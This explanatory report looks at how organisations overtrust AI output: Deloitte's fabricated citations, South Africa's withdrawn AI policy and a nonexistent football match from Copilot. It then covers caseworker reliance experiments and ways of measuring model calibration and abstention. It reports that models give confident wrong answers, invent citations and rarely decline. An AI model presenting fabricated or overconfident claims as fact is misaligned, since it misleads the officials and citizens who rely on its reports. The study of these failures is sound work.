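In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) explained what went wrong. The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, had agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyze the code. Shortly before delivering the report, Deloitte's team also used generative AI to format and complete the citations and to shorten a summary of a lawsuit by Deanna Amato, who had challenged a Robodebt debt. The team gave the AI its full list of sources, but some of the citations it produced were wrong.

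The department, DEWR, published the 237-page report in July 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it contained false references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The false references were detailed enough to look real. An email DEWR released shows that one cited pages 47 to 49 of a supposed 2021 book about Australia's welfare agency.

Deloitte's staff could have checked the references, since the firm had trained the whole team to compare AI output with the original sources. Its September letter described a review that had corrected some errors and missed others. In October, Deloitte's *Apology* (2025) went further and admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed." The department could also have checked the references, but it published the report without catching the mistakes.

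The warning came from Chris Rudge, a welfare-law researcher at Sydney University, who noticed the references and alerted journalists. The Australian Financial Review asked Deloitte about four of them on August 22, seven weeks after the date on the report. Deloitte corrected the report and agreed to give up the last payment on the contract, according to *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report*.

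The department told Accounting Times that the substance of the review stood and the recommendations had not changed. That may be true, since the team used AI on the citations only at the end. But if the recommendations never depended on the cited works, some of the references served mainly to make the report look well researched, like the forecasts that companies in Meyer and Rowan's account commissioned but nobody read.

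In April 2026, South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy 17 days after publishing it. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, an article from Stanford's CISAC research center, reports that at least six of the policy's 67 academic citations were fabricated. According to Scroll.in, the responsible minister, Solly Malatsi, said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them.

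Civil servants and outside specialists worked on the draft and the Cabinet approved it, but nobody verified the references, according to The Next Web. Each group may have assumed that another had done so. Checking all 67 references at five minutes each would have taken less than a day. If six were fake, checking 20 at random would have taken less than two hours and had an 89% chance of finding at least one of them.

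The policy would have set up an ethics board to oversee AI, so withdrawing it delayed that oversight. The press found the mistake before the policy took effect, which probably limited the harm.

### A football match that never took place

In the fall of 2025, West Midlands Police in England had to plan for a football match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The force recommended excluding the visiting fans, and a safety advisory group convened by the city council agreed on October 16. In a later report setting out its evidence, the force wrote that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United in November 2023, but no such match took place.

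Guildford (2026), the chief constable at the time, traced the mistake in a letter to Parliament to September 5, when the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to look up Maccabi's last match in the UK. The manager emailed the answer that day to the silver commander, the officer preparing the plan for the match, who noted it in the plan. The manager also presented it to senior officers on September 17, and it was still in the written report of October 23.

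Officers had reason to doubt that the match had taken place. Guildford told members of Parliament that an officer had first searched the system police use for reports on earlier matches and found nothing relevant, according to Birmingham Live's *West Midlands police chief's second apology to MPs in full* (2026). Checking West Ham's past fixtures would have shown whether the match took place.

The force also had a unit for checking intelligence but did not use it properly. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of police, found that some of the material in the force's report had never gone through that unit and that the officer in command of intelligence had not helped prepare the report. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected how the force judged Maccabi's fans.

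The false match probably had little to do with the original ban, because the advisory group made its decision a week before the written report. But the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) cites confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about disorder at a 2024 Maccabi match in Amsterdam also came from Copilot. The force included some of these claims in a letter to the group on October 10, before the decision.

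People also made errors. The report said 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed in Amsterdam, a figure Guildford later called a "professional assumption." Dutch police told Cooke the number was 1,200. The report also said Maccabi fans threw members of the public into a river, but Dutch police knew of only one person thrown into a canal, a Maccabi fan. A force this careless with evidence might well have passed on a false match record even if it had come from a person.

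The force's leaders did not know that the force had relied on AI. When a committee member asked in December whether the match had come from an AI search, Guildford answered, "No, not at all." In January, Guildford told the committee, "We do not use AI." The committee accepted that these answers were honest, but found that others in the force already knew about Copilot by the second hearing. It also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorized. An organization can therefore act on a system's output without having decided to trust the system, and its leaders cannot arrange to test a tool they do not know about.

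The committee found that the force had significantly damaged its relations with the Jewish community, mainly because it had not consulted local Jewish representatives before the ban. The JC reports that Guildford retired in January 2026 under pressure to resign, and that the acting chief suspended the use of Copilot. In August, the Independent Office for Police Conduct announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It has not yet decided whether any of them has a case to answer.

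### Could they have checked?

An organization may miss a system's errors because it cannot check for them, because it can check but doesn't, or because it has an incentive not to know. The evidence supports a main cause in each case, though some cases involve more than one cause.

| Case | Source of the errors | Who could have found them | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Fixed rules | Agency staff, who found them in 2016 | Capacity not used |
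| Robodebt | Fixed calculation | Government lawyers, who found the legal flaw in 2014 | Incentive not to know |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Machine learning and unlawful data | Managers, but hardly the reviewers | Lack of capacity among reviewers |
| Deloitte | Generative AI | Deloitte's team or the department | Capacity not used |
| South Africa | Probably generative AI | Anyone who looked up the references | Capacity not used |
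| West Midlands Police | Generative AI and officers' own errors | The intelligence unit | Capacity not used |

Lack of capacity was the main cause only in the Dutch case, and even there managers could have deleted the nationality data. It may have contributed in Michigan, where staff had a backlog and the agency's data was hard to access. Looking up a book or a football match required no technical training. In these cases, making one named person responsible for checking each claim would probably have helped more than hiring a data scientist.

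Robodebt is the hardest case for the theory that organizations overtrust systems because they cannot evaluate them. Social Services had legal advice against income averaging before the scheme began. Human Services may not have seen that advice in 2014, which could explain how the scheme started, but not why it continued through years of tribunal rulings against it. Officials who knew about the problem and hid it relied on the method because it promised savings, not because they overtrusted it.

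Being better able to test the system would probably not have stopped Robodebt by itself, because officials could have buried a bad test result as they buried the legal advice. Requiring an outside body to test such a system and publish its error rate might have worked better. But oversight agencies examined Robodebt and it continued, so the outside body would also need the skill to recognize the problem and the power to stop the debts.

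These six cases may still make lack of capacity look rarer than it is, because inquiries tend to follow errors that outsiders can recognize. A researcher can find out in minutes that a book does not exist, and people accused of fraud usually know whether they committed it. But the family of a patient whose sepsis a model missed may never learn that the hospital used a model, and if the hospital cannot test the model either, nobody will ask for an inquiry.

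## Experiments with caseworkers and civil servants

To measure how often reviewers catch a system's mistakes, researchers give people advice of known quality and count how often they follow it. Inquiries cannot show this rate. A few of these experiments have tested caseworkers, civil servants and legal analysts.

### A test on food benefits

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits, who had about four years of experience on average. These caseworkers help people apply for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US benefit once known as food stamps. They often cover a dozen or more other programs, so they can hardly be experts on all of them.

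Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. One question was whether a client can deduct the cost of traveling to a medical appointment. The answer depends on the client's age and disability status. The researchers based the questions on mistakes that government eligibility workers often make, and two experts confirmed each answer.

Of the 125 caseworkers, 31 worked alone and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had prepared the suggestions and chosen how many would be wrong, from none to 21 of the 45, which gave ten levels of chatbot accuracy from 53% to 100%.

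| Chatbot accuracy | Caseworkers | Average chatbot accuracy | Average caseworker accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | – | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 63% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 87% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 98% | 76% |

Even the worst chatbots raised caseworkers' accuracy by 8 percentage points. But in every group, caseworkers would have done better on average by copying every suggestion, and with the best chatbots they scored 22 points lower than they would have by copying. Gosciak and colleagues call this leveling off in accuracy an "AI underreliance plateau." It was most pronounced on medium and hard questions. On hard questions, caseworkers scored 22% alone and 65% when every suggestion was right, so they rejected a correct suggestion about a third of the time.

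Wrong suggestions also made caseworkers less accurate. The researchers measured this on 35 questions for which they had both a right and a wrong suggestion. Caseworkers working alone got 38% of these right. A right suggestion raised that to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it by about 18 percentage points. The loss was largest on easy questions, which about three quarters of unaided caseworkers answered correctly. A wrong suggestion cut accuracy on these by roughly two thirds, so it probably led many caseworkers away from an answer they would have found by themselves. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the exact size of that drop is uncertain.

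### The same trust for every chatbot

After the test, the caseworkers estimated what share of the suggestions had been right. Their estimates averaged 76% and were almost unrelated to actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04.

Caseworkers said they had followed about 70% of the suggestions. In their answers, agreement with the suggestions did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots, or between the start and end of the test. Agreement seemed to depend mostly on the person, since caseworkers who had accepted more earlier suggestions were more likely to accept the next one.

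A belief that does not change with quality is overtrust of one chatbot and undertrust of another. Someone who thinks a chatbot is right 76% of the time overestimates the worst one in the experiment by 23 points and underestimates the perfect one by 24. A fixed rate of agreement has a similar effect on reliance. Suppose a caseworker accepts 70 of every 100 suggestions, whether they are right or wrong:

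| Right suggestions (of 100) | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 15 |
| 90 | 7 | 27 |
| 100 | 0 | 30 |

The caseworker behaves identically in all three rows, but as the chatbot improves, the main problem changes from accepting bad answers to rejecting good ones. This also explains the plateau, because when every suggestion is right, a caseworker can be right only by agreeing. Their accuracy therefore cannot exceed their rate of agreement, and a better chatbot will not raise that limit.

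Assuming a fixed 70% acceptance rate is a simplification. Caseworkers with the worst chatbots scored 57%, slightly more than they could have by blindly accepting 70% of suggestions. They must have accepted more suggestions than they reported, or had some ability to tell good ones from bad. With only 94 people, the true correlation could also be anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.24, and more than half of them saw chatbots that were at least 96% accurate, which makes a relationship harder to detect. But the correlation would probably have been much higher if caseworkers had been good at judging chatbots.

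An agency cannot find out how accurate its chatbot is by asking the staff who use it. About three quarters of the caseworkers called the suggestions very or extremely helpful. A short test of the chatbot on questions with known answers would be far more informative, because a chatbot that is right 53% of the time has a 0.2% chance of answering ten in a row correctly.

Caseworkers who believed the chatbot was accurate also scored higher, even though their beliefs were unrelated to its real accuracy. Trusting a chatbot tended to help because even the worst one was about as accurate as a caseworker working alone. If the chatbot had been less accurate than the caseworkers, the most trusting caseworkers would probably have scored lowest.

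### How close the test came to real work

In some ways the experiment was easier for chatbots than real work would be. SNAP experts helped pick the most helpful correct suggestion for each question, and caseworkers did not have to write prompts. The questions also came with a list of possible answers, which real clients do not provide. The researchers put 89 of their questions to a working chatbot built by Nava, a company that develops technology for public benefit programs. The chatbot got 85% right as multiple choice but only 76% when answering in its own words.

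In other ways the test was harder on the caseworkers. The researchers chose the most plausible wrong suggestions they had, left out citations to the rules, and asked participants not to use Google or other tools. Nearly half of the caseworkers use Google more than once a day, so at work some of them would have looked up a doubtful answer. The caseworkers said only about half of the questions resembled situations they dealt with day to day.

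Thirty-seven percent of participants failed an attention check that required them to pick a particular wrong answer. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because real caseworkers are often distracted too. Participants who passed scored 77% with the best chatbots, almost the same as the whole group, so inattention does not explain the plateau.

The suggestions did not save time. Caseworkers typically spent 37 seconds on a question with a suggestion and 38 seconds without one. An agency that bought such a chatbot to handle more clients might be disappointed even if its answers improved.

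### Do people defer more to an algorithm than to an expert?

Caseworkers may follow a wrong suggestion because it comes from a computer, or because they tend to follow anyone's advice. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that distinguish between these explanations.

Participants imagined sitting on a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the others read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which evidence to believe.

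| Participants | Dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher: algorithm's score | Dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher: consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

In all three experiments, most people ignored the score and dismissed the teacher whose written evaluation was worst. Citizens followed the algorithm and the consultants about equally often. Civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants, a statistically significant difference.

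The civil servants took part in February 2021, weeks after the childcare benefits scandal had brought down the Dutch government. A third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among those who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the gap was smaller and could easily be due to chance. The scandal therefore probably made civil servants warier of a fictional teacher score unrelated to the tax authority's model. If officials in real agencies react the same way, one system's failure could lead them to trust a good system too little.

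An office that rejects most of a system's bad advice may still accept more of it about one group of people. In the second experiment, participants of Dutch descent dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher 12.3% of the time if she had a Moroccan surname and 8.6% if she had a Dutch one. They showed this bias whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants. The evidence for the bias is fairly weak, and the civil servants showed the opposite pattern, again perhaps because of the scandal.

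The Dutch results do not necessarily conflict with those from Los Angeles, because the two studies made different comparisons. Gosciak and colleagues compared caseworkers who saw a suggestion with those who saw none. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave everyone a score and varied only who had supposedly produced it. The Los Angeles caseworkers might have followed a supervisor's wrong answers just as often.

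The participants also had different evidence. The Dutch participants could read a personnel officer's opinion in the same table as the score, while a caseworker who doubted the chatbot had only their own memory. People may be more likely to resist bad advice when the evidence against it is in front of them than when they have to supply it themselves. Researchers could test this by attributing the same wrong suggestions to a colleague and showing some caseworkers the text of the rule.

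The Dutch experiments cannot show whether participants relied on the score appropriately, because the teachers were fictional and nobody knew who would have performed best. Most participants ignored the score, which was a mistake if it really was 95% accurate, but sensible if that figure was like the unexplained accuracy claims that vendors make to cities. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also warn that deference could grow as officials get used to systems that perform well, which a single decision in a survey cannot measure.

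### Two trials inside working organizations

Nava tried its chatbot with 61 caseworkers at six organizations in Los Angeles County for 14 weeks. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that about 65% of them used it and sent an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week. Use declined over time. Forty percent of the caseworkers who answered a survey would recommend the chatbot to colleagues. Some evidence suggested that it made the work less burdensome, but too few people took part to be sure.

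How much caseworkers relied on the chatbot also seems to have depended partly on their workplace. Heavy users tended to work at sites where staff took an active part in training, managers kept encouraging them, and colleagues helped each other. Use was higher at sites that handled clients quickly than at sites that worked with the same clients for a long time.

Chen and colleagues write that the chatbot "is estimated to improve caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%." This figure comes from the experiment with prepared suggestions, where accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points from a base of 49%. A buyer reading quickly could easily mistake it for a result of the pilot. Two of the six authors work for Nava, which built the chatbot.

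Peru's national environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, brings cases against companies that break environmental rules, and its analysts must finish each case before a legal deadline. Managers used to choose which analyst got each case, but OEFA let an algorithm take over that decision. The algorithm, which OEFA developed in 2023, used optimization, with no machine learning, to plan the analysts' work so that they would complete as many cases as possible within their capacity.

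Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested automated case assignment on 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. An algorithm drew up a list of cases for every analyst. OEFA gave 56 analysts their lists, erased the lists for the other 39, and let managers assign those cases as they thought best.

Analysts finished about 40% of all cases by the end of the year. The algorithm lowered that share by an estimated 5 percentage points, although the evidence is not strong. A gap that large would turn up about 7% of the time if the algorithm made no difference. Ferreira and Cermeño León found no sign that the algorithm changed the size of fines or the outcome of appeals.

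The loss probably occurred because managers knew their staff. They were about 15 percentage points more likely to give a complex case to an experienced analyst than to an inexperienced one. The algorithm largely eliminated this pattern, and most of the estimated loss came from complex cases. The algorithm could hardly have matched cases to people's skills, because OEFA ran it before hiring 34 of the analysts.

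Another feature of the software, a suggested completion date, did raise the share of cases that analysts finished on time, by about 4 percentage points. The dates seemed to work mainly when managers had assigned the cases, but that difference could be due to chance.

The Peruvian agency relied on the algorithm whether or not its analysts trusted it, because the algorithm had already filled their lists. OEFA had simulated many possible allocations and picked one with high projected productivity. If it had moved every analyst to the new system at once, it would have seen that projection and evenly balanced workloads, but it would have had no comparison group assigned by managers to reveal the loss. The trial may exaggerate the managers' advantage because they had fewer analysts to assign than usual and could give each one more thought. It also did not test letting managers change the algorithm's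 lists.

### The argument over human oversight

Many governments let agencies use algorithms for serious decisions if a person reviews the results. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that take this approach. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

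Green first objects that people cannot do what these policies ask. An organization can easily satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions by having someone approve whatever the computer produces. Giving staff real discretion does not solve the problem, because they are bad at judging when to use it. Police in London thought a face-recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule risk scores that favor releasing a defendant, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

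Green also argues that reviewing a prediction is harder than making one. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. The SNAP experiment fits this argument well. The best chatbots gave caseworkers suggestions that were 98% accurate, but after the caseworkers applied their own judgment, their answers were only 76% accurate. The argument is weaker for outputs that people can check by looking them up, such as the false references in Deloitte's report.

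Green's second objection is that a review requirement makes a bad system look safe. Officials can praise an algorithm for being better than people and, when someone criticizes it, point to the people who check it. Ontario's minister similarly defended AI scribes by saying that doctors always review the notes. The requirement also shifts blame to frontline staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face match, the vendors and the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed the investigators. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they had chosen to use the system.

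A court can make the same mistake. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

The main reply to Green is that review can work when reviewers know something the system does not. *Better Together?* reports a child-protection trial in which an algorithm used past records to predict whether a child would enter foster care within two years. Teams of about five workers also knew what the latest caller had reported and could discuss it. With the scores available, they investigated about the same share of families as before but chose them better, and fewer children went to the hospital with injuries.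 Investigations of the highest-scoring children did not increase, so the workers were not simply following the scores. Their notes suggest that the tool led them to notice other information, such as recent changes in a family.

*Better Together?* also estimates that the workers and the algorithm together did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This estimate is less certain than the drop in injuries, because legal and practical obstacles kept the researchers from including a group in which the algorithm decided by itself.

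Workers at the Allegheny County hotline also caught some of their system's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examined calls where the software had shown a miscalculated risk score. Workers were more likely to override a score when it was far off, apparently because they used what the caller said or checked the records. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. When a score was too high, they clearly corrected for it only in the highest-risk group. Green acknowledges this study but thinks most of the evidence points the other way.

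Extra information may be necessary for good review, but it is not enough. Judges know things about a defendant that a risk score leaves out, yet they still overrule the score badly. The child-protection workers had other advantages, including a tool designed around their needs and a team to argue with. The trial did not test them separately, so it is unclear which ones an agency would have to copy.

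Green proposes moving the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm for serious decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and give evidence that the planned human review works. The public would then have to approve. The proposal makes sense even if Green is too pessimistic about reviewers. Review helped in child protection but lowered accuracy in the SNAP test, so an agency cannot assume that its own reviewers will help.

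But an agency that cannot test an algorithm probably cannot test its reviewers either. It might rely on evidence from a different kind of work, where reviewers know different things, or write a justification that nobody can check. The rule would also need to allow trials. The evidence in *Better Together?* exists only because an agency used the tool on real families before anyone knew whether it would help.

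### From one caseworker to an agency

A test of individuals counts each wrong answer separately, but a chatbot can give everyone in an agency the same wrong answer. Suppose 1,000 clients a year ask the same easy question about SNAP. Judging by the Los Angeles results, caseworkers without the chatbot would get it wrong about 250 times. If they used a chatbot that had the rule wrong, they would get it wrong about 750 times. If one person noticed and corrected the chatbot, the number would fall to about 150. Having someone to collect caseworkers' doubts and correct the chatbot could therefore matter more than how skeptical each caseworker is.

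The caseworkers in the experiment had no supervisor counting their overrides and no client waiting for an answer. They used the chatbot for only about half an hour, so the experiment can't show whether they would stop checking its answers after months of mostly good ones. An agency could help staff judge when to rely on the chatbot by testing it and telling them which topics it handles badly.

None of these studies randomly assigned whole organizations to different conditions, which would be the most direct way to study institutional overtrust. Researchers could offer the same chatbot to 60 agencies and give half of them an independent report on its accuracy. They could then compare how many agencies in each group bought it, how much time they set aside for review, and whether they canceled it when it performed badly. Such a trial would be expensive, because 60 agencies count as only 60 observations,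 however many caseworkers they employ.

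## How a model can estimate and state its own uncertainty

The Los Angeles caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. An agency might get better judgments if the chatbot indicated its own doubt with a number, a hedge such as "probably," or a refusal to answer. These signals can help only if they match how likely the chatbot is to be wrong.

### Calibration and separation

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated model gives 45% confidence, its answers are right 45 times in 100 on average (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*). A model that gives 90% confidence for each of 100 answers but gets only 70 right is overconfident by 20 points.

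Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps. A tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin, and weights it by the number of answers in that bin. If the same model also states 60% confidence in 300 answers and gets 55% of them right, its ECE is (100 × 20 + 300 × 5) / 400, or about 9 points. Researchers usually write this as 0.09.

The result depends partly on where the tester draws the bins, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*. Bins with few answers are also unreliable. A perfectly calibrated model that gives ten answers at 90% confidence will get eight or fewer right about a quarter of the time.

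A chatbot can also be well calibrated on average but overconfident on one kind of case. For example, it might give 90% confidence to each of 100 answers, 80 about housing and 20 about disability, and get 90 right. If 76 of the housing answers (95%) and 14 of the disability answers (70%) were right, its ECE would be zero, but staff who handle disability claims would be using an overconfident chatbot.

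A calibrated model may still not help an office choose which answers to check. The table compares three systems that each get 850 of 1,000 answers right, in an office that has time to check 200.

| Confidence the system gives | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Errors among the 200 least confident outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 85% every time | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 | About 30 |
| B: 95% on 800 outputs, 45% on 200 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 110 |
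| C: 99% on the same 800, 90% on the same 200 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 110 |

AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

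System A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores are no better than chance for choosing which outputs to check. System C is overconfident, but its scores help its office find as many errors as System B's do. They would still mislead someone who looked at a single output, because System C's "90%" outputs are right only 45% of the time. A and C have almost the same Brier score, so a buyer who saw only that score could not tell them apart.

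An office that knows the correct answers to enough cases could adjust System C's stated confidence by replacing "90%" with "45%" and "99%" with "95%." A more general method, temperature scaling, makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme until they fit a set of test cases. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that this calibration comes from outside the model. The adjustment may stop working when the vendor changes the model. Relabeling can't help System A, because all its outputs have the same number.

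### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every possible one. If it gives "B" a probability of 80% in a multiple-choice question, a tester can use 80% as the model's confidence in that answer. This takes no extra computation, but the tester needs access to the probabilities, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that vendors of commercial models often don't reveal them.

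Longer answers are harder to score. A model might put 50% on "The deadline is 30 days" and 40% on "You have 30 days to appeal." Each sentence looks doubtful, although the model has put a total of 90% on a 30-day deadline. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes this as mixing uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about phrasing. Length also lowers a sentence's probability. If a sentence has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 95%, the whole sentence has a probability of only 36%.

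Models that reason in writing before they answer have the opposite problem. Their reasoning has usually settled on an answer before they write the final one, so the answer's tokens get high probabilities even when the reasoning was a guess. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, using a small model they had trained to answer questions from a set of paragraphs. The token probabilities of its final answers had an ECE of 0.36, but their AUROC was 0.72, the highest of any method tested on that task. The probabilities therefore resembled those of System C.

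### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. This works in any chat window and needs nothing special from the vendor.

When a model states its confidence as a number, that number is also generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate* argues that a model learns how people express confidence, which may have little to do with how often the model is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, give nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A hospital might choose a model of that size to run on its own computers and keep patient data private. Some larger models do much better, so asking a model for its confidence can work, but a buyer has to test the particular model.

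A model can also express its confidence in words such as "possibly" or "certainly." Ulmer and colleagues found in 2025 that the wording of five commercial models varied heavily with the subject and the conversation. Calibration errors reached 44%, and in some cases the models used confident wording more often when they were wrong. Readers also disagree about what these words mean, which adds another source of error.

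### Comparing repeated answers

A tester can put the same question to a model several times and see whether the answers agree. The best-known version, semantic entropy, has three steps:

1. Collect several answers to the question, with the model's usual randomness switched on.
2. Group answers that mean the same thing. A second model typically does this by checking whether each answer implies the other.
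3. Measure how widely the answers spread across the groups.

*HalluScan* (2026) gives the formula as *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. With natural logarithms, *H* is 0.80 if seven of ten answers give an appeal deadline of 30 days, two give 60 and one gives 90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

This method does not require the vendor to reveal any probabilities, but the vendor must let the buyer rerun each case, and ten answers cost about ten times as much as one.

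A tester can check a long document one claim at a time. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compares a claim with 25 new responses to the same prompt and records whether each one supports it, contradicts it or does neither. A clinic could check an AI scribe's notes this way. If a note says "no masses found" but only two of 25 new notes from the same recording mention masses, the scribe probably invented the finding.

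Asking a model the same question several times can expose some guesses, because the answers differ. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different wrong dates. But answers from one model can share the same fault, so agreement among them doesn't show that they are correct. When they asked the same model ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK," it answered two or three every time, although the correct number is one.

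A model's answers to the same question can also differ harmlessly. If a claimant can prove an address with a lease, a utility bill or a bank letter, a model that names a different document each time has made no error. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) warns that small changes to a model can considerably shift the probabilities of its answers, so a buyer who has set a limit on acceptable disagreement may have to reset it after an update.

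### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. An agency could use it with a model that sorts claims into categories and gives each category a probability. To get sets that are right at least 90% of the time, it would:

1. Collect 99 past claims whose correct category it knows.
2. Give each claim an error score, equal to one minus the probability that the model put on the correct category.
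3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th, which might be 0.85.
4. For each new claim, list every category with an error score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives a new claim a 70% chance of being about housing, 20% disability and 10% childcare, the set contains housing and disability. The set has one category for claims that are easy for the model to classify and several for hard ones.

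The guarantee holds if the new claim is the same sort of claim as the old ones, because its error score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all 100 claims. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the cutoff, so the set includes the correct category. With *n* past cases and a permitted error rate of α, the cutoff is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

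This works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because a poor model produces larger sets. The vendor does have to reveal probabilities or some other score. The method also assumes that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new benefit rule, a different group of applicants or an updated model can break that assumption, and then the guarantee fails.

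Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average across all claims. If the sets contain the right answer for 95% of ordinary claims but only 45% of a rare type that makes up a tenth of claims, overall coverage is still 90%. The 90% is also an average over the samples of past claims that the agency might have drawn, so with only 99 claims, the real coverage could easily be 85% or 95%.

Free text is harder because there is no fixed list of categories. The agency could build each set by asking the model the same question several times, but the set cannot contain the right answer if the model never produces it. The method also requires cases with known answers, which many organizations using AI lack. An agency that has them could also use them for an ordinary accuracy test.

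### Declining to answer

An organization can use any of these estimates to withhold answers below a chosen confidence level. Developers can also train a model to decline to answer on its own.

Abstention raises accuracy but also withholds some correct answers. If System B withheld its 200 least confident outputs, the office would avoid 110 errors and lose 90 correct answers. The remaining 800 would be 95% accurate, up from 85%. A vendor could then truthfully advertise 95% accuracy without mentioning that the product leaves a fifth of questions unanswered, so a buyer needs to know both the accuracy and the share of questions answered.

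A model can refuse to answer for reasons other than doubt. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked models for particular words from well-known books, most of the refusals were about copyright. An agency that counted every refusal as uncertainty would overestimate such a model's uncertainty.

Models can also decline to answer too rarely. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 Columbia Journalism Review test in which chatbots had to identify news articles from short extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged 7.5% of its responses and never declined. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which training models to reason made them worse at declining questions that have no answer.

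### Why training can produce overconfidence

A language model tends to be fairly well calibrated after the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which show that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after this stage. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good responses.

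A calibrated model still makes mistakes. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model's error rate on such facts after pretraining will be at least about equal to the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of all the birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know," but common tests discourage that.

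| Points for each answer | Average score for a guess with a 60% chance | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Right 1, wrong 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Right 1, wrong −3 | −0.6 | 0 |

If a test counts only right answers, a guess always scores at least as well as declining to answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, a guess with a 60% chance of being right loses points on average. More generally, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes a guess worthwhile only when its chance of being right is above *t*. A penalty of 3 corresponds to a threshold of 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%.

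Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know." A developer who picks the version of a model with the best scores will therefore tend to pick one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues propose that mainstream tests penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. They think adding a few tests for hallucination would not be enough as long as the main tests reward guessing.

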